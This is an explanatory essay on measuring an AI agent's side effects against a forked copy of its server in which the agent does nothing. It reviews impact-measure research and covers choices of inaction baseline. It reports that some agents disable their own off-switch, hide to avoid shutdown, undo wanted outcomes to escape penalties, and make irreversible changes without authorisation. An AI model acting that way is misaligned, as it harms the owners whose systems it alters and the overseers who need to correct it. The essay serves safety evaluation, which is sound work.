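# Measuring a language-model agent's side effects against a forked copy in which it does nothing

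## Why side effects are measured against doing nothing

A side effect of an AI agent is a change that the agent causes and that its task did not require. Finding side effects means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Engineers can only guess at the latter for a robot in a kitchen, but for a language-model agent that works through commands on a computer, they can sometimes run it. They copy the machine, let the agent act on the original, leave the copy alone, and compare the two some time later. The idea of comparing against inaction comes from AI safety research of the 2010s on "impact measures", which researchers tested in very small simulated worlds. The tools for copying a running machine quickly come from systems software, some of it only months old.

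### Agents, harnesses and the state they change

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness runs it in a loop, as Guo, Chen and colleagues describe in *Planarian* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring the state that agents change. The harness sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a shell command, edit a file or use an online service. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until it determines that the task has ended. Examples of harnesses include Claude Code and Codex, which write software, and OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

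The environment state is everything that the agent's actions can change, including files and running processes on the machine and records that outside services hold, such as rows in a remote database or entries in a calendar. Dong, Du and colleagues point out in *DeltaBox* (2026) that in early text-only tasks, an agent could take back a bad step by cutting it from its own history. A coding agent that has run `rm`, the command that deletes files, can't undo the deletion this way, because changing the history doesn't restore the file.

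Many harnesses run local tool calls inside a container, a group of processes that share the host machine's operating system but see only their own files and one another. The harness starts the container from an image, which is a stored file system with the needed software installed, and deletes it when the task ends. This limits the damage a bad command can do to the host. It also separates the part of the environment state that software can copy from the part it can't, such as mail already sent to a customer.

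### Baseline and deviation measure

In one standard example, a robot carrying boxes bumps into a vase and breaks it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, counts this as a side effect because the robot could have gone around the vase. In another, a cooking robot breaks eggs to make an omelette, which is not a side effect because the omelette can't be made without breaking them.

A designer who worries about the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But an office holds a great many things that a robot might spoil, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that nobody can list them all. An objective that mentions only the box amounts to indifference about everything else, and the robot will then wreck a good deal for a tiny gain in speed. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wrote it in *Penalizing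 side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The deviation measure $d$ is a number for how far $s_{t+1}$ is from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that number. With a sensible $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

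Splitting the penalty this way is useful because the two parts go wrong in different ways. Consider the deviation measure. One natural choice is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline. Let $R(x; y)$ be 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, smaller the more steps it needs to get there from $x$, and 0 if no route exists. The measure is then $1 - R(s; s')$. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which looks at every possible state $x$ and averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach:

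$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Each additional broken vase increases the number of states the agent can no longer reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised this from states to goals. Its measure, attainable utility, adds up how much an action changes the best score the agent could still achieve on each of a set of auxiliary goals. It counts gains as well as losses because an agent that hides to avoid being shut down has become more able to achieve goals, and its designers would want to know. In the paper's experiments, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

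None of this carries over directly to a server. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states and conceded that the exact measure is intractable in anything more complex than a small grid. On a real machine, one uses cruder measures, such as the number of files that differ or the bytes lost. These give the same score to losing 40 GB of junk and losing 40 GB of irreplaceable accounts, so some judgement about what people care about is needed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said she thought it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and neutral about values.

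### What a before-and-after comparison gets wrong

The simplest baseline is the machine's starting state. An evaluator records the machine before and after the agent works, then lists the differences. This takes few computing resources and doesn't require running a second copy of the machine.

For example, an agent might work on a small server that runs a web shop. The server's logs rotate at ten past every hour, when a scheduled program closes the current log file and opens a new one. A backup runs at 02:00. The shop sends a receipt for each purchase through an outside mail provider. At 14:00 the owner asks the agent to free disk space. The agent deletes 40 GB of old archives, which the backup needs, and schedules the clean-up to repeat every week. Somebody checks the result at 14:15.

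| | At 14:00 | At 14:15, after the agent | At 14:15, had the agent done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old archives | present | gone | present |
| Weekly clean-up job | absent | present | absent |
| Logs | last rotated at 13:10 | rotated at 14:10 | rotated at 14:10 |
| Shop's orders | up to 14:00 | up to 14:15 | up to 14:15 |

A before-and-after comparison sets the second column against the first and finds four differences. Two of them, the rotated logs and the new orders, would have come about anyway. Nothing in the comparison marks them off from the other two. Even the figure for the task itself is slightly off, because the change in free space mixes the agent's 40 GB with whatever the shop and the logs wrote in the same quarter of an hour. Setting the third column against the second leaves the archives and the clean-up job, which is the right list of what the agent has changed so far. (Whether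 each item is a side effect is a further question. The owner did ask for space, but not for a weekly job or for a backup without its archives.)

A before-and-after comparison can also miss a side effect. If the agent had switched off log rotation at 14:05, the old log would still be open at 14:15, as it was at 14:00, and the comparison would find less change in the log files than if the agent had left rotation alone. The interference is visible only by comparison with the third column, where the log rotates at 14:10.

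That second error becomes serious once somebody trains an agent on the score. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for distance from the initial state would resist every source of change, including other people's actions. Turner and colleagues noted that such a penalty would count even the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested the concern in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's moves and a customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it moves the world away from its starting state.

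Agents trained with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi away when the baseline was the starting state. Their scaled performance was 0, where 1 is the best possible, compared with 0.8 for an agent with no penalty. With an inaction baseline, agents using the same deviation measures scored close to 1. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the starting state could still be reached, caused no interference, but only because that state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. On the server, the equivalent of taking the sushi would be stopping log rotation or preventing the shop from recording orders.

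Before-and-after comparison works when the agent is the only source of change, and much current practice meets that condition. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, flags a run if the agent deletes, alters or adds files in a code repository without being asked. If nobody else writes to the repository during the run, the files would have stayed in their original state had the agent done nothing. Even then, some cases still needed manual inspection, because running a program can modify text files that the agent never meant to touch.

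An alternative to using a baseline is to record what the agent's own commands do, and several tools do roughly this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that shows the agent every file created, changed or deleted after each command, and lets it undo the changes. The paper tests it on eleven routine-looking commands with hidden destructive effects, which no agent reliably prevented without it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes running a command in a sandbox before anyone approves it. In one case, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. Records like these would immediately catch the deleted archives on the server, but they are weaker on consequences that pass through other programs. The backup program fails at 02:00, when none of the agent's commands is running, and a log rotation that never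 happens leaves no write to record. Finding these effects requires a comparison with the copy in which the agent does nothing, and that copy has to be followed for long enough. The table at 14:15 also lacks the failed backup, because the backup doesn't fail until 02:00.

### Where the comparison with inaction came from

The most developed early proposal is by the philosophers Armstrong and Levinstein, whose *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* carries the date 2015 on its title page and appeared online in 2017. They had a far more powerful machine in mind than a disk-cleaning agent. An AI told to filter spam, they observed, could meet its goal by shutting down the internet. They gave the AI the utility function

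$$U = u - \mu R$$

in which $u$ is the ordinary goal, $R$ a penalty for impact and $\mu$ a scaling factor. They bounded $u$ and left $R$ unbounded, so that no gain on the goal could buy an unlimited amount of disruption.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, the paper describes a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has low impact if the world given that the signal arrives ($X$) is not too different from the world given that it doesn't ($\neg X$).

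At the level of atoms the two worlds will always differ, and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compared them only on a very large set of coarse variables, perhaps billions, with the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange among their examples. Writing $V_w$ for the values those variables take in a world $w$, one version of the penalty is

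$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

They left out variables tied too closely to whether the AI was on, such as its own electricity use. Anyone comparing two copies of a server has to exclude similar variables, such as the harness's own log of the session.

Similar ideas were circulating at the time. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a "null policy" of standing still. Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated encyclopedia entry, measures distance from the result of a "null action". Krakovna, on AXRP, credited Armstrong and Levinstein with introducing the comparison. In their version the agent was never there, whereas later researchers used an agent that is present but does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note this difference in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side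 Effects*, and it matters because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

Doing nothing was easy to arrange in the environments those researchers used. The environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, are boards of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent can move left, right, up or down but has no action for standing still. Turner and colleagues added one, a "no-op", and stated its existence as an assumption. Krakovna and colleagues assumed a no-op with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, and used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would follow from it. Both assumptions are easy to meet on a board of a hundred cells with fixed rules.

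Measuring an agent's impact is harder outside gridworlds. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) list what an AI needs to judge its own impact: a default world, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what its action will do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) judged that existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, mainly because they require the state to be observable, and advanced agents act in settings that nobody can fully observe. Doing nothing can serve as the default, but Krakovna wrote in 2018 that no-op actions "are not always available or meaningful". Amodei and colleagues noted that suddenly doing nothing is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

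Forking starts a second, independent environment from the state of a running one. For anything inside the copy, this removes the need for a model that predicts what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. To find out what a server would have done by 14:15, for example, an evaluator can run the copy until 14:15. The evaluator still has to define what counts as the agent doing nothing.

As of late 2026, no published system appears to run a copy of the environment in which the agent does nothing and penalise the agent for the difference. Sandboxes such as DeltaBox can fork a running environment within milliseconds, but they do this mainly so that agents can try out alternatives or train on many copies at once. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati penalise language-model agents for departing from a default such as deferring or doing nothing,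 but they use evaluators' scores to measure the departure.

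## What doing nothing means for an agent that uses tools

The designer of a gridworld can add a move for standing still whose effect is clear, but a server has no such move. Krakovna's 2019 slides, *Measuring side effects*, list "How to define inaction outside toy environments?" among the open questions. A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, introduced a "baseline policy", a rule for what happens by default. The paper assumes this rule is given and leaves the choice of it to future work.

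Their experiments approximated the rule from the agent's experience. If the agent had already tried doing nothing in a state, it used the outcome it had seen. Otherwise, it assumed that the state would stay the same. On the web shop's server, that assumption would be wrong within minutes, because orders arrive and logs rotate. A fork makes the assumption unnecessary, but the agent in the copy can do nothing in several ways. It could end its turn, issue an empty command, wait, refuse the task, or hand over to a default policy. The evaluator could also kill the agent's process or never start it.

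These options lead to different histories, and the choice among them determines what counts as interference. The 2020 paper defines interference as departing from the baseline policy for any purpose other than the task. If the baseline policy closes a browser window, an agent that leaves it open for no reason is interfering.

### Ending the turn

The agent can reply in words without requesting a tool, and current harnesses treat that as the end of the job. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting Claude models operate a desktop, includes a sample loop that stops and marks the task complete when a reply contains no tool request. OpenAI's *Computer use* tells developers to repeat the loop until the model stops returning computer calls. The sample program in Google's *Computer Use* prints "Agent finished" when this happens.

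Neither Anthropic's seventeen desktop actions nor OpenAI's nine include one for finishing or giving up. The loop that runs the agent instead ends when the model requests no action, whether the model has succeeded, refused, asked a question or made an idle remark. The loop can also end too early. Anthropic warns that the helper in its sample handles only desktop actions. If the model requests only a shell command, the loop ends unless the developer handles that command in the same pass.

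What happens after the loop ends depends on the harness. Google's sample closes the browser in clean-up code that runs however the loop ends, and the driver in OpenAI's quick start also closes the browser. One of OpenAI's recipes for running a desktop in a container leaves the desktop running after the script exits so that the developer can inspect it. Another starts the container with the option `--rm`, which discards the files inside as soon as the container stops.

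A harness that cleans up when an agent ends its turn can ruin the comparison. Suppose the agent in the no-action branch ends its turn at 14:00 and the harness deletes its container. At 14:15 the other agent is still working, and every file in its container looks like something the agent added, because the no-action branch no longer has any files to compare against. The evaluator can avoid this by switching off the clean-up in both branches, or by letting it run in both before comparing them.

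### Empty commands and waiting

An empty command keeps the loop going. In a Unix shell, `true` does nothing and reports success. Google's sample contains a close equivalent for browsers. When the model issues a command to open a browser that is already open, the program skips the action but still waits for the page to settle, sleeps for a second, takes a screenshot and calls the model again. Even this skipped action takes time and leaves entries in the harness's log. On other systems, an empty command may also reset an idle timer, keeping open a session that would have expired.

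The larger difficulty is that the model gets another turn after the empty command. To keep the agent inactive, the harness has to replace every later request with an empty command until it reaches its turn limit, which by default is ten in Anthropic's sample and five in Google's. The branch then ends as it would if the agent had finished.

All three companies offer an explicit wait, which they intend for slow-loading pages rather than for inaction. Anthropic's lasts up to 300 seconds, Google's lasts five, and OpenAI's sample code implements it as a two-second sleep. The backup on the shop's server runs twelve hours after the owner's request, so reaching it would take 144 of Anthropic's longest waits, 8,640 of Google's or 21,600 of OpenAI's. It makes more sense for the harness to stop calling the model and leave the session open.

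Waiting can also have side effects, because an open session can hold things that other programs need. If the agent has begun a database transaction that locks the orders table, the lock stays for as long as the agent waits, and the shop can't record new orders. An agent that carried on and released the lock would then appear to have repaired the shop when compared with the no-action branch. Waiting is therefore a good stand-in for inaction only if the agent holds no locks, open transactions or half-edited forms when the wait begins.

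### Refusing and giving up

The sample loops described above handle a refusal like any other reply without a tool request. Benchmarks do distinguish it from success. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of the 361 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, are impossible by design, usually because the instructions ask for something the application can't do, and the model is supposed to say so. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also requires the agent to identify any missing prerequisite or conflict between requirements. The paper's benchmarks provide a certified "abandon" action for this, which the agent takes once the obstacle is evident.

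That condition makes refusal a poor baseline for most purposes. An agent often has to open the application, read the files or try a command before it can know that a task is impossible, and these steps are part of the task rather than inaction. A refusal also gives the user a reason, which may prompt them to rephrase the request. Refusal is a better baseline for the narrower question of what would have happened if the agent had declined a task that it went on to carry out.

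### Killing the agent, or never starting it

Killing the agent's process stops its next request, but not necessarily what it has already started. A request that has reached an outside service goes ahead, and programs the agent started may keep running. A file may be left half-written. A database usually rolls back an open transaction once it detects the lost connection, but changes the agent has already committed remain.

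The damage from killing an agent depends on when it is killed. Anthropic's models can return several desktop actions at once, for instance a click on a text field, some typing and a screenshot. Killing the agent after the click is harmless because it only leaves the cursor in an empty field, but killing it after it has emptied one table and before it has filled another does harm. Stopping the agent only between complete actions reduces the risk, but a task can consist of many actions that make sense only together.

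If the agent never starts, none of this arises. The harness opens no session, creates no workspace and logs in to nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build this difference into their mathematics. The usual model of an agent has a table $P_a$ for each action $a$, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes that action. They add a separate table, $P_\emptyset$, for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. Write $H^\emptyset$ for the history that this table produces, and let $r^*_\gamma$ score a history by the designer's true preferences, with later states counting for less. The expected score,

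$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*_\gamma(H^\emptyset)\big],$$

is what they call the baseline value. An agent that scores below it has made things worse than having no agent.

Earlier writers treated switching the agent off and never deploying it as interchangeable. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe Armstrong and Levinstein's version of doing nothing as switching the agent off. In a comment the same year on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, compared it to never deploying the agent. In a gridworld, where the agent has done nothing yet, the two are equivalent. But on a server that an agent has worked on for an hour, switching the agent off leaves that hour's changes in place.

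Never starting the agent is the cleanest baseline for measuring the side effects of a whole task, but the evaluator must copy the server before the harness touches it. This baseline also can't isolate the effect of a command that the agent issues forty minutes into the job.

### Handing over to a default policy

The remaining option is for something else to take over from the agent. On the shop's server, this could be a short script that undoes open transactions, releases locks, puts the shop back online and alerts an engineer. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can pass any decision to a human. The baseline in that proposal is an agent that passes every decision to a human. In a comment under Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy and using it as the default, to capture what should normally happen.

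A default policy can stop safely in cases where killing the agent can't. But the policy has its own effects, and the comparison measures the agent against them. If the script reopens the shop and the agent doesn't, the closed shop counts as the agent's effect, even if it was closed before the agent arrived. Marklund and colleagues raise a related objection to a definition of reward hacking that compares an agent with a freely chosen reference policy, because an agent can fall short of a good reference policy without doing harm. The more competent the default policy is, the more the comparison measures general skill rather than side effects.

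### The user in the no-action branch

A forked copy of a server doesn't include its owner, whose response to the agent's inaction may change the server. Suppose the owner of the shop wants disk space at 14:00. If the agent returns without having done anything, she may repeat the request, pass the job to a colleague, delete the archives herself or leave the disk as it is. The server runs on untouched only in the last case. The same problem arises if the agent is never started, because she still has a full disk. Marklund and colleagues allow for this in a Minecraft example, where a person building a city goes on improving it if nobody deploys the agent. An evaluator with a forked server can use a real person or a simulated one to supply the owner's actions, or leave them out.

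A real person gives the most believable response but can't be copied into both branches. If the owner responds in both, what she sees in one affects what she does in the other. If two people take a branch each, differences between them affect the comparison. They also have to treat a copied shop with no real customers as if it mattered. Using real people seems worth the trouble only for a few important cases.

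A simulated person, usually a second language model with a description of the user and the task, is inexpensive to run, and the evaluator can copy it along with the server. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used simulation on a fairly large scale in ToolSandbox, a benchmark that simulates both the tools and the user. At each of 1,036 decision points, they cloned the environment and ran every permitted kind of next step in its own copy: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. After that one forced turn, the agent carried on as usual.

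None of the four options is doing nothing, and asking the user is no substitute for it. In 4.3% of the copies that began with a question, the agent still went on to make an irreversible change without the required authorisation, compared with 3.4% to 4.8% for the other three options. Liu and colleagues scored each choice by task success, with deductions for interaction and for such unauthorised changes. Always asking scored 0.165 below the best single fixed choice, and only always making the irreversible change did worse, though some tasks do call for a question first. In a no-action branch, the harness would have to keep the agent from acting both before and after the user's answer. Otherwise the branch only shows a different way of doing the task.

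A simulated user also adds variation. When Liu and colleagues repeated their procedure three times, the best option changed at 345 of the 725 decision points that the runs shared, though they didn't measure how much of this came from the simulated user. A more worrying problem for a baseline is that the agent's measured effect depends on the character somebody writes for the user. For example, a patient simulated owner waits until evening, while an impatient one deletes the archives at 14:05.

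Silence means that nobody answers before the horizon, the time at which the evaluator compares the branches. It is easy to reproduce and doesn't require inventing a character. It is also realistic over fifteen minutes, since people often leave an agent to work and come back later, but less so over the twelve hours to the backup, because the owner would have to ignore a full disk all evening. Assuming silence will sometimes lead the evaluator to blame the agent for too much. If the owner would have deleted the same archives herself at 15:00, the backup would have failed without the agent too, but it succeeds in a silent no-action branch.

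The evaluator also needs a rule for confirmation requests that are pending when the server is forked. Anthropic recommends asking a human to confirm actions with serious consequences. In Google's scheme, the program doesn't carry out an action that the user denies, and may then either tell the model or end the session. Nobody in the do-nothing copy will answer a pending request, and some harnesses will eventually time out and apply a default answer. The evaluator should set that default to "no", since a "yes" would carry out the agent's action in the branch meant to exclude it.

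For most purposes, assuming that the user stays silent seems the best default, provided that the horizon is short and the evaluator states the assumption. If a reply from the user would plausibly change the result, the evaluator can run a second no-action branch with a simulated user to see by how much. If the two branches give very different results, the measured side effect depends mostly on a guess about what the user would do.

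### When doing nothing does harm

The obvious objection to using inaction as the baseline is that doing nothing is sometimes the harmful choice. Krakovna's 2019 slides include the example of a driver on a winding road who goes off the edge by doing nothing. In a later example from the debate on baselines, a motorist measures how much the other drivers affect her journey by comparing it with a world in which they do nothing. If doing nothing means falling asleep at the wheel, there are crashes everywhere in that world and she sits in a huge traffic jam, so by this measure the other drivers help her enormously just by staying awake.

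If doing nothing means instead that the other drivers never left the garage, nobody crashes, but the roads are empty and she could drive at 120 miles an hour. Compared with that, every other driver is constantly holding her back. Neither baseline matches what people normally mean by one driver affecting another. A third baseline, in which the others drive as she expected them to, does match. Under it, ordinary driving has roughly no impact, and a driver who falls asleep has a lot. But it requires finding out what she expected, and she may not have had a definite expectation.

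The three baselines have close counterparts on a server. Killing the agent halfway through a job is like the driver falling asleep, never starting the agent is like leaving the car in the garage, and running a default policy is like driving as people expect.

Krakovna answered the objection in the comments under her 2020 post, saying that the baseline represents "what happens by default" and not what should happen. It filters out events that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. A commenter, Adam Shimi, felt that killing someone by not acting was different from not killing them by not acting. Krakovna replied that impact measures don't make such judgements. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. Designers would usually have to supply human judgement for each environment to specify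 what should happen, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

A half-finished database migration is a good test of this answer. A migration changes how a database arranges its records. Suppose the shop is moving its customers' addresses to a new table and has to go offline while a program copies them, but everything stops halfway through the copying.

If a contractor abandoned the migration yesterday and the owner has asked the agent to finish it, Krakovna's answer works. In the no-action branch the shop stays offline, which is bad, but the agent didn't cause the outage and it is what would happen without the agent. The comparison therefore correctly attributes the shop's return to the agent.

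The answer fails if the agent took the shop offline and the evaluator forks the server halfway through. The no-action branch again shows a closed shop, but this time the agent closed it. If the evaluator treats that branch as the default, the closure doesn't count as the agent's side effect, and reopening the shop counts as a deviation. Krakovna's post contains a similar case, in which a car has accelerated towards a crossing and doing nothing from then on takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. She used the case to criticise baselines that restart after each action. It limits her reply in the same way, because the default is free of the agent's influence only if it begins before the agent has acted.

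Her answer also leaves out failures to act. An agent might have the job of restarting the shop's mail program when it crashes. One night the program crashes, the agent does nothing, and customers get no receipts. The two branches match, so the agent has no side effects. That result is correct, and it answers the objection as stated. But the agent is useless, and the owner needs an ordinary test of whether it does its job to find that out.

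So a null action that is good for measurement may be bad for real use. In a disposable copy, an evaluator can let the migration hang and watch the orders fail. An operator who has to stop a live agent halfway through the same migration should use a default policy that finishes or undoes it.

| Candidate | What the environment does next | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| End the turn | The user gets a message. The harness may close the browser or delete the container. | To see what happens if the agent hands the task back |
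| Empty command | The harness logs the command and calls the model again until it reaches its turn limit. | To skip one action in a run that otherwise continues |
| Wait | Sessions, locks and open transactions stay in place, and other programs may get stuck behind them. | For short horizons, when the agent holds nothing that others need |
| Refuse | As with ending the turn, but the user also gets a reason and may rephrase the request. | To judge whether the agent should have declined |
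| Kill the process | The database undoes open transactions. Committed steps, half-written files and requests already sent remain. | To study crashes and emergency stops |
| Never start the agent | Scheduled programs and people carry on without it. | To measure the side effects of a whole task, with a copy from before the harness starts |
| Hand over to a default policy | The policy takes its own steps, such as undoing a migration and alerting an engineer. | When stopping halfway is dangerous and people agree on the normal procedure |

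## When to fork and what each branch then does

An evaluator who has chosen what "doing nothing" means must also choose when it begins. One option is to fork the server once, before the task, and keep the agent out of the copy. The other is to fork again before every action, so that each copy includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions but no later ones. If the agent takes ten actions, the first option shows what the whole task changed, and the second shows, for example, what the seventh action changed given the six before it.

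Krakovna and colleagues define both baselines with the same notation. Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at step $t$ if the agent acts normally for $k$ steps and then does nothing. The inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$, in which the agent has never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is $s_t^{(t-1)}$, in which the agent has skipped only its latest action.

### The sushi and the vase

The sushi restaurant described earlier was one of two conveyor-belt worlds, and it tests for interference. The stepwise and inaction baselines both prevented interference there, because in both the customer eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving the dish alone.

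In the second world the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and it should then stay put for the rest of the 20 steps. An agent with no penalty does this almost every time, with a scaled score of 0.98. The inaction baseline compares the world with one where the agent never acted and the vase broke, so an agent that saves the vase is penalized at every step for the difference. Since it has already collected its 50 points, it puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Undoing a wanted effect in this way to bring the world back to the baseline is called offsetting.

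Whether the agent offsets also depends on the deviation measure. Krakovna reported in 2018 that relative reachability led to correct behaviour in both worlds. The later experiments showed that, with the inaction baseline, this holds only if the measure ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state and counts only losses of reachability. The agent could always put the vase back, so under that measure, taking it off the belt incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. When the measure counted steps, relative reachability scored 0.

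With the stepwise baseline, none of the penalties led to offsetting. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the conveyor belt, in the same step that it receives the reward. After that, the saved vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would bring a second penalty.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away under relative reachability and attainable utility | Saves the vase and leaves it |
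| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then puts it back under most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase and leaves it |

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with attainable utility in five small worlds. Their agent passed all five tests with a stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, it failed only the vase test. With the starting state as the baseline, it blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its own off-switch. Their more general reason for preferring the stepwise baseline was that people respond to what an agent does. If the shop owner reorganises her folders after the agent's first clean-up, the inaction baseline counts her new arrangement as the agent's effect for the rest of the job. A stepwise baseline counts the new arrangement only against the action that prompted it.

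### Inaction rollouts

Comparing the branches immediately after an action misses any effects that happen later. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both branches. By the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline is forking from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks in both branches and the agent is never penalized.

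The remedy is to let both branches continue with the agent idle, which is known as an inaction rollout. One rollout starts from the state after the action, and the other starts from the state in which the agent skipped it. The vase breaks only in the first rollout.

Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at one later moment. Their agents planned nine steps ahead, and the results didn't depend on the exact length as long as the relevant events fell within it. Krakovna and colleagues objected that a single comparison misses whatever happens after it, and used a weighted average over all later moments instead:

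$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of a state by some standard $x$, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular other state from it. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. The penalty depends on the difference in $RV_x$ between the two branches. If $V_x$ is the same in both branches for $k$ steps and differs by a constant amount from then on, $RV_x$ differs by $\gamma^k$ times that amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks after two steps counts at 98% of full weight, and one that breaks after a hundred steps at 37%.

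A branch on a real server can't run forever, so the evaluator has to pick a horizon. Saving a list of files at several points before then gives a rough estimate of the average without more forks.

### The procedure for a task of N actions

In stepwise comparisons with rollouts, neighbouring comparisons can share a branch, so the evaluator doesn't need two new branches for every action. The evaluator fixes an end time $T$, for example 02:30 the next morning if the backup at 02:00 matters. Let $B_t$ be the state of the server at time $T$ if the agent takes its first $t$ actions and then stops for good.

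1. Before the harness touches the server, the evaluator copies it. The agent never starts in this copy, which runs on to $T$ and becomes $B_0$.
2. After each action except the last, the evaluator makes another copy. The agent stops in the copy and carries on in the original.
3. After action $N$ the agent has finished. The original runs on to $T$ and becomes $B_N$.

This gives $N+1$ branches, in each of which the agent is idle from some point onward. The impact of action $t+1$ is $d(B_{t+1}, B_t)$. For example, $B_3$ shows the result of the third action and is the baseline for the fourth. The impact of the whole task, compared with doing nothing, is $d(B_N, B_0)$.

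Because $T$ is fixed, the evaluator follows the first action for longer than the last. If $T$ is 14:15, the effects of an action at 14:01 have fourteen minutes to appear, while those of an action at 14:14 have only one. $T$ therefore has to be late enough for the final action's effects to appear. Using the same $T$ for all branches also prevents differences in elapsed time from affecting the comparison, since each branch has had the same hours of orders and log rotations.

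If $d$ is a metric, the step impacts limit the effect of the whole task. A metric is a measure of distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical states, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route. Applying the triangle inequality along the chain from $B_0$ to $B_N$ gives

$$d(B_N, B_0) \le \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} d(B_{t+1}, B_t)$$

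The argument requires only that the measure obey the triangle inequality. The number of files that differ between two copies obeys it because it is a metric. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it isn't a metric, but it also obeys the inequality. Some natural-looking measures violate it, such as the square of the difference in free gigabytes, under which two deletions of 20 GB score 400 each but 1,600 together.

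The two sides can differ greatly when the agent undoes something. Suppose it takes four actions on the shop's server, nothing else on the server responds to them, and $d$ counts the files that differ in contents, permissions or existence.

| Action | Impact of this action, $d(B_{t+1}, B_t)$ | Difference from never starting, $d(B_{t+1}, B_0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Locks 200 product images while it measures them | 200 | 200 |
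| 2. Deletes 50 old archives | 50 | 250 |
| 3. Unlocks the images | 200 | 50 |
| 4. Adds a weekly clean-up job | 1 | 51 |

The step impacts add up to 451, but the task as a whole changed 51 files. The difference of 400 comes from locking the images and then unlocking them, which count for 200 each. Both totals are correct. In $B_1$ the agent stops with the images locked, and they stay locked until $T$, while in the real run they may have been locked for a minute. The 200 for the first action is therefore the damage the agent would have left behind if it had crashed at that point, which an operator may want to know. For how the server ended up, the relevant total is 51.

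Step impacts also depend on the order of the actions. Suppose the backup can use either of two copies of the archives, and the agent deletes both. Only the second deletion breaks the backup, so the failure is counted entirely in that step's impact, although neither deletion would have caused it alone.

Another weakness is that the null action can itself cause damage that hides the agent's side effects. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, on the winding road mentioned earlier, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing leads to a crash that spills the coffee anyway. On the server, if stopping at any point during a migration leaves the database unusable, the neighbouring branches all contain an unusable database, and comparing them can miss smaller side effects.

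### Skipping one action instead of stopping

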